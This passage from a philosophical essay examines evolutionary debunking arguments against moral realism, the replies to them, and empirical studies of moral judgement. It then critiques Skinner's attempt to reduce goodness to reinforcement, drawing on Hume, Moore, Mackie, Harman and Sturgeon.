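Street compares someone whose values evolved without any relation to the truth to a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides decide the course. The boat could get there, but only by luck. A realist might answer that people have been reflecting on their values for thousands of years and so have done some steering. Street replies that people reflect by testing some value judgements against others. If most of their original judgements were wrong, so were the ones they used to correct the rest.

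Street prefers to explain value judgements by comparing them to reflexes. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and the judgement that one should help a helper also links a situation to a response that helped our ancestors reproduce. That link would have been just as useful if the judgement had been false. Judgements about predators are different, because noticing a predator helped our ancestors only if there was one. Street's account also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Someone who thinks natural selection favoured true value judgements cannot explain that tendency in the same way without saying that outsiders deserve worse treatment.

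Street concludes that value depends on what living things value. "Before life began, nothing was valuable", she writes. On this view, it is no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that evolution led people to think it is. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, because a judgement may conflict with the rest of what they value. Her example is someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment but would drop the idea after thinking it through.

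Skinner's account escapes the dilemma in much the same way. If evolution had made different things reinforcing, different things would be good by his definition, so he does not have to assume that what people evolved to pursue happens to match what is good. But he would not count as a realist in Street's sense, because she requires value to be independent of both people's opinions and their unreflective tendencies to be drawn to things, and what reinforces a person depends on those tendencies.

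### Joyce's version

The philosopher Richard Joyce reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He asked readers to imagine discovering that they believe something about Napoleon only because someone once slipped them a pill that produces the belief. They should stop relying on the belief until they find other evidence, although it may be true. Joyce's argument about morality has the same structure:

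1. People evolved a tendency to make moral judgements because it helped their ancestors to cooperate.
2. That explanation works whether or not any of the judgements are true.
3. If the explanation of a belief works whether or not it is true, the belief has no justification unless there is other evidence for it.
4. Nobody has such evidence for moral judgements, so they have no justification.

The argument needs more than the fact that moral judgements were useful, since arithmetic was useful too. Joyce describes a person who is running from three lions, sees two of them give up the chase, and decides that it is safe to slow down. This would be a fatal mistake because three minus two is one. We cannot explain why arithmetic helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true, but Joyce thinks we can explain why morality helped them without assuming that moral judgements are true. He had defended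 an error theory on other grounds in 2001, but this argument is only about whether moral beliefs are justified.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Arnon Levy and Yair Levy find empirical and theoretical reasons to question the evolutionary hypotheses behind Street's and Joyce's arguments. Street herself called her hypotheses speculative and asked only what would follow if something like them were true. Most of her critics have accepted them for the sake of argument and attacked later steps in her argument.

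### Replies to the debunkers

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists have to explain any match between people's value judgements and independent truths about value. He offers an explanation in which neither causes the other. A falling barometer goes with an approaching storm because low air pressure causes both. In Enoch's account, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains plainly, survival connects judgements and truths in a similar way. Natural selection favoured creatures whose value judgements helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, those judgements will often favour things that really are good, even though nobody evolved an ability to detect goodness.

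But natural selection would have led people to judge that survival is good. Street calls such replies question-begging because they assume the truth of judgements that the argument has put in doubt. Similarly, a person who had taken Joyce's pill could hardly defend his belief about Napoleon by repeating it.

The philosopher Katia Vavova thinks that Street's ban on using value judgements creates at least as much trouble for the debunker. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, she separates two claims a debunker might be making. One is that people have no independent reason to think their moral beliefs are true. But they have no independent reason to trust their senses either. They can check their eyes against their ears, but not all their senses at once. If lacking an independent check is enough to discredit a belief, then almost every belief is discredited, and the facts about evolution make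 no difference.

The other claim is that evolution gives people a positive reason to think their moral beliefs are mistaken. To support this, the debunker has to show that the beliefs that helped our ancestors to reproduce differ from the true ones. Racism is an example only if suspicion of people who looked different was once an advantage and racism is wrong. A debunker who may not use any moral belief cannot assume that racism is wrong. If the debunker may assume this, realists may reply that pain is bad and survival is good, and they can then use Enoch's explanation again.

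Vavova's reply blocks the inference from an evolutionary origin to the conclusion that most moral beliefs are false, but it does not give realists the explanation Enoch was looking for. In a later paper, *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, she argues that people either have no reason to worry about their moral beliefs or have one and can correct themselves.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, asks, roughly, whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He considers both answers so that he doesn't have to assume any value judgement. If the answer is yes, evolution has led people close to the truth by making them value pleasure and avoid pain. If it is no, people are badly wrong about something very basic, and it is no longer far-fetched that most of their value judgements are mistaken. Either way, he argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already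 had.

Other realists defend the idea that natural selection favoured people who recognised truths about value, which Street thought scientifically hopeless. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. It is easiest to defend for ethical naturalists. If goodness is an ordinary natural fact, noticing it might have helped our ancestors as much as noticing fires and cliffs. Street answers that naturalists must still explain how people came to identify the right natural fact with goodness, and she thinks the dilemma applies to that explanation too.

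Joyce's argument has drawn similar objections. He has more recently claimed that nobody has a believable account of how moral facts could explain the processes that produce moral judgements. In *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, Sinclair (2018) replies that whether this is true depends on what we may assume about moral truth, and that some such assumptions are reasonable. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, Jaquet (2025) also finds Joyce's reasons for distrusting moral intuitions unconvincing.

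The argument may also apply more widely than debunkers want. Natural selection presumably influenced people's sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. People who had seen many tigers eat meat and took this as a reason to expect the next one to do so were more likely to survive. Selim Berker's teaching handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common objection that Street's argument would make reasons for belief depend on people's attitudes too. Street accepts this extension, which would include the standards scientists use to judge the evidence for evolution.

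### Brain scans and moral dilemmas

Some debunkers attack only particular moral beliefs. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2020) mentions an argument of this kind against the belief that incest is always wrong, though it lists philosophers, including Vavova, who doubt that such arguments can succeed. The psychologist Joshua Greene made one of the best-known attempts, and he began with brain imaging.

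In 2001 Greene and four colleagues scanned people's brains as they answered 60 questions about what to do. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, and ran two experiments with nine people in each. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of the switch and disapprove of the push, although both sacrifice one life to save five.

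The researchers classed the footbridge case as "personal", because the agent directly inflicts serious harm on a particular person, and the switch case as "impersonal", because the agent diverts an existing threat. Other questions had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train. During personal dilemmas, the scans showed more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of the act in a personal dilemma than to disapprove of it, as if they had to overcome an emotional response. The researchers found no such delay for the other questions.

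In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the delay came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected an outrageous act, such as pushing a disliked boss off a building. Without those dilemmas the effect disappeared. Greene accepted the criticism and pointed to a newer experiment, published in 2008, in which people judged dilemmas while also watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed people by about three-quarters of a second when they approved of a sacrifice, but it did not slow them when they rejected one or change how often they approved.

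Reading emotion from the scans is also problematic because the same brain areas are active during many other tasks. Danilo Bzdok and colleagues pooled imaging studies in 2012 and found that moral judgement involved many of the areas that people use to think about other people's minds. Brain damage gives better evidence about causes. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that six patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes involved in emotion approved of harmful sacrifices more often than other people did. The sample is small, but the result fits Greene's view that emotion contributes to the usual refusal.

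The pattern of judgements is much better established than the explanation for it. Edmond Awad and colleagues put the trolley dilemmas to 70,000 people in 42 countries, and reported in 2020 that people in every country were more willing to use the switch than to push. On average across countries, 81% approved of the switch and 51% of the push. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues reported that, among 27,502 people in 45 countries, people in every broad cultural region disapproved more of a sacrifice when the agent used physical force. Neither team scanned anyone's brain, so these large samples don't directly support the small imaging study of 2001.

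### Berker's objection

Greene later argued that people should put less trust in the judgement that pushing the stranger is wrong. He thought this judgement came from an automatic emotional response to physical violence, while approval of sacrificing one person to save five came from deliberate reasoning. The philosopher Peter Singer similarly used the imaging results to defend the view that people should judge actions by their consequences.

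Selim Berker answered them in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He pointed out that coming from emotion does not discredit a judgement, since emotions may respond to things that matter. He thought the best version of Greene's argument was that the judgement responds to something morally irrelevant, such as whether the agent harms someone at close range. But no scan can show that closeness is morally irrelevant. Greene needs a moral judgement for that, and then he only needs to know that people respond to closeness. He could learn this without scanning anyone's brain, by varying the stories and asking people what they think, as Bago's team did.

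Greene has since replied that science can still make a difference by revealing influences that people had not noticed. For example, if researchers found that juries sentence some defendants more harshly because of race, most people would have a reason to distrust those sentences, because they already believe that race should not matter. This is a fair defence of using psychology in ethics, but it does not conflict with Berker's main point. This finding would matter morally only because people already hold a view about race, and brain scans would add little to the finding.

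### Whether people think morality is objective

Ruse and Wilson assumed that people believe in an objective morality. Psychologists have tested that assumption, and the results depend heavily on how they ask. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey of more than 35,000 American adults, for example, 33% said that there are clear standards of right and wrong and 64% said that right and wrong depend on the situation. Those in the 64% may still believe in objective morality, because a moral realist can agree that lying is wrong in most situations and right when it saves a life.

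In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked Princeton students whether statements of fact, ethics, social convention and taste were true, false or just opinions. They also told the students that someone else disagreed with them, and asked whether that person must be mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was mistaken. The students treated ethical statements as almost as objective as facts, and as much more objective than conventions or tastes. But they were far more likely to treat it as a fact that shooting into a crowded street is wrong than to treat claims about abortion or assisted dying as facts, even when they had strong views on those subjects.

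Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people's belief in moral objectivity also depends on who disagrees. They asked people about two individuals who reach opposite verdicts on the same act. People mostly thought that one must be wrong if both came from the same society. They agreed with this less if one belonged to a very different culture, and less still if one was an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love. When people think about aliens like those Ruse and Wilson imagined, many seem to give up the belief in objectivity that Ruse and Wilson thought evolution had given everyone.

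Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright thought earlier studies had not made the options clear enough. In a 2020 study, they explained the different views of morality to participants, checked that people had understood, and measured their opinions in several ways. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought the truth of a moral statement depends both on their own beliefs and on those that prevail in their culture. The participants may have learned to give these answers from the explanations, though the researchers had tried to keep the explanations neutral.

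David Moss and Lance Bush raised a more general doubt in the same year, arguing that most people do not understand these questions as researchers intend. Someone who says that neither side of a dispute about abortion has to be mistaken may mean that there is no truth about abortion, but she may also mean that she cannot tell who is right, or that the two sides have different cases in mind. If many people answer in these other senses, the percentages are a poor measure of what they think about objectivity.

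These findings cannot show whether morality is objective, but they bear on what would follow if it is not. Error theorists assume that ordinary moral claims imply objective values. If Pölzler and Wright are right, many people's claims imply no such thing, so the absence of objective values would not make those claims false. The findings also challenge Ruse and Wilson's view that people cooperate because they believe morality is objective. If most people keep their promises without believing this, their cooperation must have another explanation. In support of Ruse and Wilson, Liane Young and A. J. Durwin reported in 2013 that passers-by were about twice as likely to give to charity after a question that suggested moral realism. But the experiment relied on a brief prompt to change behaviour, and many experiments of that type have failed to replicate.

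### Moral rules in different societies

Other evidence concerns what people approve of, regardless of why they think it is right. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues published a study of 60 societies around the world. They expected people everywhere to approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They searched more than 600 ethnographic sources for passages on whether people thought such behaviour good or bad.

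They found 962 such judgements, and in 961 of them people thought the behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of others. The researchers found most of the seven kinds of behaviour in most societies and in every region, but they did not find all seven in every society's records. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies, using a computer to count words related to each kind of behaviour, and reached a similar result.

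The agreement is impressive but limited. Curry's team looked for approval of cooperation and did not study rules about sex, food or religion in the same way. People who all approve of helping their group can still disagree about who belongs to it. They can also disagree about what to do when loyalty to a brother conflicts with fairness to a stranger, and many moral disputes are of this kind.

Even complete agreement would not settle whether the shared judgements are true. Agreement is good evidence when people have reached their views independently, but clocks set by one master clock will agree even when it is wrong. Street and Joyce think natural selection is a shared source of this kind, and they would expect people to approve of cooperation whether or not moral realism is true. Curry's results fit this view, but they also fit a reply that a naturalist could make, that cooperation is both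 common and good because it makes people's lives go better.

Drawing a conclusion from moral disagreement is no easier. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people's different ways of life explain it better than the idea that they perceive objective values badly. But people can disagree even when there is a fact to discover. Doctors disagreed for decades about whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and they settled the question because they could agree on what would count as evidence. If people who share all the relevant facts and reason carefully still disagree about a moral question, that is some evidence that they have no reliable way to answer it. Surveys rarely test this, because they do not first make sure that people agree about the facts.

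### What philosophers think

Philosophers have had time to consider Street's and Joyce's arguments, which do not seem to have caused a move away from moral realism. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly from English-speaking countries, to take the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 responded. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% anti-realism, compared with 56% and 28% in 2009, though the two surveys did not cover exactly the same people. When the 2020 survey offered more specific positions, only about 5% chose error theory.

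The philosophers answered the trolley dilemmas much as other people do. About 63% of them would turn the switch and 13% would not, while 22% would push the man off the footbridge and 56% would not. Long training in ethics has not removed this difference between the two cases, which Greene attributed to an emotional alarm.

These figures count against any suggestion that informed people now regard values as illusory. They are weaker evidence that moral realism is true. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and people who think that moral questions have no answers may be less likely to make a career of studying them. Philosophers also read many of the same books, so their opinions are not independent. And nobody can check whether philosophers are usually right about morality in the way that forecasts can be checked against the weather.

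## Whether goodness can be reduced to reinforcement

If good things are positive reinforcers, as Skinner held, scientists can test some value judgements by experiment. To find out whether music is good for a prisoner, for example, they could let him earn an hour of it by working and see whether he works more. But the result would show only whether music reinforces his work, so someone could accept it and still reject Skinner's definition of good things as whatever reinforces.

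Rottschaefer addresses the narrower worry that the account might be circular. It would be if researchers identified a value by the behaviour it increases and identified that behaviour by the value. He replies that they can first record how often the behaviour occurs without the consequence. They can also identify the consequence separately, from people's reports of good feelings or from its connection with biological needs. So researchers can measure reinforcement, but it may still not be the same thing as goodness.

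Chemists who proposed that water is H2O could test the idea on liquids that everyone already called water. To test Skinner's definition in the same way, we need examples of things that are good and things that are not, and choosing them requires value judgements. We can then find out by experiment which of the examples are reinforcing, but without those judgements no observation could show whether the definition is correct.

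### Hume's gap

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. A conclusion about what ought to happen does not follow from premises that only describe what happens. Smoking causes cancer, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to stop smoking unless we add that people ought to avoid cancer. The extra premise is easy to overlook because hardly anyone disputes it.

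In *Faith, Fact, and Behaviorism*, Staddon uses eugenics to show how much can depend on such a premise. Its supporters, including many leading scientists, relied on the fact that selective breeding works on humans as it does on dogs. They also assumed that the human race needed improving and that they knew how to improve it. North Carolina's Eugenics Board, which oversaw forced sterilisations, operated until 1977. Much of the eugenicists' biology was poor, but correcting it would not have settled whether a state may sterilise people for the sake of later generations.

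Staddon thinks Skinner was just as unreflective about what counts as an improvement. On Staddon's reading of Hume, knowledge alone cannot make anyone act, so all motivated action depends on beliefs that science cannot prove. Skinner had an answer to this version of Hume's point. In *Science and Human Behavior*, he described a man who jumps out of the way of a car. The man jumps because quick movement has got him out of danger before, and because his ancestors survived by moving quickly. We may say that he chooses life over death, but that choice is not what makes him jump. On this account, he can act without any unprovable belief about the value of life.

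Hume's point about logic is unaffected. Suppose the man let go of a child's hand to jump. A complete explanation of his jump would not settle whether he ought to have held on.

Skinner rejected the division between facts and value judgements. In "Freedom and the Control of Men" (1955–56), excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he complained that scientists had unsuspectingly agreed to keep to "what is" and leave "what ought to be" to others. He asked what sort of wisdom the non-scientist was supposed to have. The question is fair because politicians and priests have no obvious expertise that scientists lack, but it doesn't show that scientists have the expertise either.

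Skinner preferred to rank statements by how confidently people can assert them, from established facts down to guesses. People are often unsure what to do because they are unsure what will happen, and then his ranking helps. But a patient may know that an operation will give her six more months of life, most of them in pain, and still not know whether to have it.

### Skinner's translation of "ought"

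Skinner also tried to show that many sentences containing "ought" already state facts. He suggested that "You ought to take an umbrella" may be a prediction that you will find it reinforcing to take one. He broke the prediction into three statements: keeping dry is reinforcing to you, an umbrella keeps you dry in the rain, and it is going to rain. Scientists can test all three. Someone may also say the same sentence just to make you take an umbrella, and Skinner called this use "a concealed command".

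If the translation is right, "You ought to take an umbrella" follows from Skinner's three statements in the same way that "He is unmarried" follows from "He is a bachelor", because of what the words mean. That would explain how writers get from "is" to "ought", as Hume had asked. When Staddon made similar charges in an earlier essay, the philosopher Max Hocutt (2009) replied in *Naturalist Moral Theory* that the supposed fallacies were important contributions to a naturalistic understanding of ethical choice and language.

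The translation's practical attraction is that it lets data support a claim about what people should do. Ruiz and Roche illustrate this with traffic rules in *Values and the Scientific Culture of Behavior Analysis*. A person who says that drivers should obey the rules is referring indirectly to the police who enforce them and to the accidents that happen when drivers break them. Figures for traffic tickets and accidents are then evidence for the "should".

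Skinner applied the same method to "You ought to love your neighbour". He translated it into two statements: other people's approval is positively reinforcing to you, and your group approves of loving one's neighbour. Suppose a woman's elderly neighbour has broken his hip, and her sister tells her that she ought to do his shopping. On Skinner's translation, the sister means that the woman finds approval reinforcing and that her group approves of this kind of help.

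Skinner's account fits much of what we know about "ought" statements. It explains why they often influence what people do, why they have less influence on people who do not care what others think, and why different groups say "ought" about different things.

But neither statement includes the reason the sister would probably give for helping, which is that the neighbour's hip keeps him from carrying his own shopping. If the town despises the neighbour and shuns anyone who helps him, Skinner's second statement is false, and so, on his translation, is the claim that the woman ought to help. Yet many people would think that he now needs her more. If she is indifferent to approval, the first statement is false, but few people would accept her indifference as an excuse.

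She might also be sure that nobody would ever find out whether she had helped. Newman, Reinecke and Kurtz (1996), in *Why be moral*, observe that many theorists have explained why people in general should behave morally, but have struggled to explain why someone should when they are safe from detection. Some appealed to a god who is always watching. This is a difficulty for many moral theories, and Skinner could reply that after years of approval, helping may have become reinforcing in itself. But that reply only covers people with the right upbringing, and it implies that anyone without one has no obligation to help when nobody is looking.

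Treating "ought" as a concealed command does not fill these gaps. In 1965 the philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that people use moral words in sentences that neither praise nor forbid anything. Someone may say, "If she ought to do his shopping, she ought to ask him what he wants," without having decided whether she ought to do it. The speaker is not telling her to do the shopping, so the first "ought" cannot be a concealed command.

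### Moore's open question

The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for definitions of "good" in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question is sensible, even when the answer is yes, so Moore concluded that the two words have different meanings. He thought that every definition of "good" in natural terms would fail this test, because goodness is a simple property that the natural sciences do not study. He called identifying goodness with a natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

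Skinner's definition fails Moore's test. A gambler may understand the words "reinforces" and "good", know that a slot machine reinforces his playing, and still wonder whether that is good.

However, two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. In 1780, someone who knew what "water" meant could sensibly ask whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. It is, but nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the word's meaning. Many ethical naturalists now say that goodness may be like this. Moore's test shows that "good" and "reinforcing" are not synonyms, which leaves open whether goodness and reinforcement are the same property.

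It is not clear which of these claims Skinner was making. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, as quoted by Ruiz and Roche, he wrote that what a group calls "good" is a fact, and that it is what the group's members find reinforcing. This sounds like a claim about how people use the word, and if so, Moore's argument counts against it. If Skinner was claiming to have discovered what goodness is, he needed the kind of support chemists had for saying that water is H2O. Their theory explained how water behaves and fitted nearly everything people already called water. Skinner's theory would have to fit most of what people already believe about good and bad things.

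### The sadist

Cruelty is an obvious test of Skinner's definition of good things as positive reinforcers. If a man tortures people more often because they scream, their screams are positive reinforcers for him and therefore good by that definition. Rottschaefer reports that three philosophers discussed this case in 1976 and 1977. Gilbert Fulmer used the emperor Caligula as his example and argued that Skinner could not escape the relativism this case implies. George Graham also doubted that Skinner could escape it. Hocutt accepted the relativism and took it to be Skinner's own view.

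Hocutt's reading makes Skinner consistent. If goodness is a relation between a thing and a person, the screams can be good for the torturer while the pain is bad for the victim. But someone who has to decide whether to stop the torture already knows that the torturer wants to go on and that the victim wants him to stop. She wants to know what to do, and she can't learn that from these two relations.

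Rottschaefer thinks all three philosophers confused reinforcement with pleasure. He also thinks they were wrong to consider only what reinforces individuals and societies, because a science of behaviour looks for reinforcers common to the whole species. He is right about pleasure, but the torture example doesn't depend on it, because screams that make the man torture more are reinforcers whether or not he enjoys them.

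Skinner's definition contains no such restriction, and even with one, some cruelty would probably count as good. In 1965 Azrin and two colleagues reported that squirrel monkeys receiving electric shocks learned to pull a chain that gave them a ball to bite. The long history of revenge makes it plausible that hurting an enemy similarly reinforces angry people everywhere. If it does, revenge is good by the amended definition. The restriction would also leave out some things that seem good. Few people find proving theorems reinforcing, but it may be very good for those who do.

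Skinner was also more of a relativist than Rottschaefer's account suggests. Ruiz and Roche quote him as writing that each culture has "its own set of goods", that what is good in one culture may not be good in another, and that to recognise this is to accept cultural relativism. A Roman might have called the gladiatorial games good while an early Christian called them evil. If each was reporting what his own group found reinforcing, both could be right, and they were not disagreeing about the games, although they would certainly have thought they were.

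The psychologist Marion Steininger (1983), in *Critical Questions for the Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, doubted that facts about the species could settle disputes about what is good. She pointed out that human beings normally have two feet, and that we know which conditions affect how feet develop, but that this does not tell us whether it is good or bad to bind girls' feet.

Rottschaefer, in *The Limitations of Ethical Theory*, answered that she expected too much. Psychology and biology can identify values that are general to the species, such as health, fulfilling work and justice, and these provide an initial case against mutilation. To decide what to do in a particular situation, people also need experience and knowledge of the circumstances, and he argued that no ethical theory can make those decisions for them.

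This is reasonable for hard choices, such as whether to risk one's health to keep a job one loves. But it doesn't answer Steininger's objection, because she asked why facts about the species count for or against a practice at all. Rottschaefer said that health, work and justice are good because they fulfil human potential. But people also have a potential for cruelty, and someone has to judge which potentials are worth fulfilling. He acknowledged that he still seemed to commit the naturalistic fallacy. In the space he had, he said only that naturalism should be compared with rival theories and that he thought it would do better.

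### Survival as the final standard

Skinner did not think that immediate reinforcement settled every question of value. He wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* that the crucial issue concerned another use of "ought", which implies a more remote consequence, and he proposed the survival of the culture as that consequence. In *About Behaviorism* (1974), which Steininger quotes, he said that other values "eventually take second place to survival". He could therefore reply that the screams may reinforce the sadist and still be bad by the standard of survival, because a group whose members torture one another is unlikely to last.

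Skinner acknowledged difficulties with using survival as a standard of value. A practice may help a group to survive in one period and harm it in another. A surviving culture is not necessarily better than one that has perished, since it may have had weaker competitors. He also accepted that in some circumstances a group will survive only if many of its members submit to slavery. Together with his remark that slavery makes the enslaved less effective, this implies that survival counts against slavery only where slavery weakens the group. Most people who condemn slavery do not think its wrongness depends on whether it weakens the group.

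The behaviourist Gerald Zuriff argued in 1987 that the survival standard conflicts with Skinner's definition of "good". Ruiz and Roche set out his reasoning. Under that definition, a group's values are whatever its members find reinforcing, which researchers have to discover by observation. Many groups do not treat the survival of their culture as good for its own sake, so there is no evidence that it is a value for them. Such a group makes no factual error when it rejects survival as a standard. Scientists cannot correct it by showing that its practices endanger its survival, because the dispute is about whether survival should decide the matter.

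This objection is hard to avoid because it uses only Skinner's own premises. If he says that survival is good even for people who do not find it reinforcing, he gives up his definition of the good as what is reinforcing. If he keeps the definition, survival is just one reinforcer among others, and is the final standard only for people who already treat it that way.

Staddon's main objection is more practical. To use survival as a standard, we would have to predict which practices will help a culture to last, and he thinks evolution is too unpredictable for this. In a 2004 essay that Ruiz and Roche discuss, he cited a study, sponsored by the tobacco company Philip Morris, that put the benefit to the Czech state at $1,227 for each smoker's death, because the state saved on pensions, housing and health care. He suggested that a society that encourages smoking might be more successful than one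 that has to support many old people. We can sometimes identify a fatal practice in hindsight, although most cases are much less clear than that of the Shakers. This celibate religious sect could grow only by making converts, and it declined.

Skinner had seen this problem too, and called it "a very serious one". He asked whether happy people are the most likely to survive, and whether a government that gives everyone security will still have energetic and inventive citizens. He answered that science improves people's guesses, and that they should keep experimenting with their practices. That is a decent reply to the complaint about prediction, which anyone who judges actions by their long-term results has to face. The smoking example raises a different problem. Even if smokers' early deaths did help a society to last, few people would see that as a reason to encourage smoking.

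Skinner admits, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 7* (2021), that there is no good reason to care whether an economic system lasts. This follows from his translation of "ought". "You should be concerned" would mean that you will find concern reinforcing, which may be false if your culture has not taught you to care. Skinner called this "so much the worse for your culture", but by his standard "worse" could mean only that the culture is less likely to last, which the person has already said he does not care about.

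Skinner also denied that anyone needs to choose survival as a value. He thought people who learn what their practices lead to will tend to act on that knowledge, much as the man jumps away from the car. This may be a correct prediction, but it gives no reason to prefer a culture that lasts to one that doesn't. In the essay at chomsky.info, Chomsky asked what objection Skinner could still have to methods of control that ensure "the survival of a culture". His example was a well-run concentration camp in which the inmates spy on one another. Skinner could oppose the camp because he thought control by threats has bad results in the end, but that objection would depend on the camp failing.

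Rottschaefer takes survival in Skinner's sense to include well-being and the fulfilment of human capacities, and so thinks it is a mistake to oppose survival to other basic values. On this reading, the camp fails even if it lasts for ever. But then we can't tell whether a culture has survived just by checking whether it still exists. We first have to decide what well-being is, which is the kind of question survival was supposed to help us decide.

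Steininger also noted that a culture can change so much that it is unclear whether it has survived, and that the different kinds of survival can conflict. She wrote that if Western culture survives in its present form, few or no human beings may be left. Rottschaefer accepted that Skinner's theory provides no procedure for resolving conflicts between values.

### Whether values would be strange, or would explain anything

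Skinner may have chosen the wrong natural property. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie gave a more general reason for doubting that values exist. He thought that when people call an act wrong, they mean that it is wrong regardless of what anyone wants. An objective value would therefore have to bind everyone who recognised it, including people with no interest in obeying. Nothing else in nature is like that. For example, a person can know everything about a stone's weight and chemistry without learning that he must do something about it.

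Mackie thought people would also need a special faculty to detect such values, since nobody can see or measure a demand. He also found it mysterious how values could depend on ordinary facts. People say an act is wrong because it inflicts pain for fun, but he could not see what connection this "because" refers to. He concluded that objective values do not exist and that ordinary moral judgements are false because they assume such values do.

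A property can be strange and still exist, as physicists have often found. Skinner could also say that Mackie's argument does not affect him because reinforcers are not strange. Researchers detect them by counting responses, and biologists can explain why food is good for a hungry animal. Mackie would answer that Skinner has changed the subject, because knowing that something reinforces you is not the same as knowing that you must pursue it. This answer depends on Mackie's view of what ordinary people mean by moral words, and surveys give only mixed support for that view.

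Harman's argument, also from 1977, compares two observations. In the first, a physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The proton helps explain why she saw the trail. In the second, someone turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. To explain this reaction, Harman said, we need to know what the children did and something about the observer's upbringing and psychology, but we do not need to assume that the act really was wrong. The physicist's observation is therefore evidence for protons, but the second observation does not seem to be evidence for moral facts.

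The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the mid-1980s that we explain things by moral facts all the time. We say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved, and that he would not have done it otherwise. Likewise, if the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the observer would not have condemned them. Harman asks us to imagine the same burning cat without the wrongness. Sturgeon thought this possible only if our moral beliefs are badly mistaken, just as a proton-like trail without a proton is likely only if our physics is badly mistaken. If physicists may rely on their theory to explain the trail, he saw no reason to stop us from relying on our moral beliefs to explain the reaction.

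Sturgeon showed that Harman had treated the two cases unequally, but it is less clear that he showed that moral facts explain anything. If the fuel light in a car had not come on, the car would not have stopped a mile later, but the light did not stop the car. Similarly, the wrongness of burning the cat might accompany the cruelty that causes our reaction without contributing to it. Harman pressed this kind of objection in 1986 and wanted an account of how the wrongness makes a difference.

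If wrongness just is some natural property of an act, it explains whatever that property explains, so a successful reduction would give moral facts a role in explanation. Harman allowed for this from the start. He compared moral facts with colours, which may be real because they consist in facts about surfaces, light and observers. Reinforcement helps to explain what people do, and perhaps also what they call good. But many other things explain what people do, and we would still need a reason to identify goodness with reinforcement in particular. Sturgeon thought that moral facts could be natural facts even if nobody ever defined them in non-moral terms, so the failure of Skinner's definition would not refute naturalism.

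### Reduction and illusion

Physicists reduced heat to the motion of particles without denying that heat exists. Chemists once explained burning by the escape of a substance called phlogiston, but when they found that oxygen explained burning better, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. They eliminated phlogiston rather than reducing it, and nobody can do both to the same thing.

So even if values are only reinforcers, it doesn't follow that they are illusory. In a sentence reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner wrote that "Any list of values is a list of reinforcers". If that is true, everything on the list exists. The claim that values are illusory needs the opposite premise, that when people call things good, they are not talking about reinforcement or anything else.

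Skinner's reduction succeeds only if enough of what people believe about goodness is true of reinforcement. Good things and reinforcers both usually include food and relief from pain, and both attract people and vary with circumstances. But people also believe that a torturer's satisfaction does not make torture good, that a whole society can be wrong about slavery, and that someone who does not care about his neighbour still ought to help him. Skinner could say that these beliefs are mistaken, as people were mistaken when they thought that thunderbolts were weapons of the gods. There is no rule for how many such beliefs he can reject and still be describing goodness, but these are some of the beliefs that people hold most firmly, so there is a good case that he is describing something else.

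If Skinner is describing something other than goodness, goodness might be another natural property, such as whatever makes lives go well, or it might be the simple property that Moore believed in. Only someone who rules out all these possibilities, as Mackie tried to, can conclude that values are illusory.

Hocutt had defended Skinner's ethics, but later objected in *The fruits and fallacies of Fred Skinner on freedom* that Skinner had redefined freedom as behaviour without causes, and that nobody can prove freedom unreal by redefining it. A wild horse is free in the ordinary sense because nobody is restraining it, although its behaviour has causes. Similarly, if Skinner does not mean by "good" what other people mean, his findings about reinforcers cannot show that what they mean does not exist.

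## How value judgements enter scientific work

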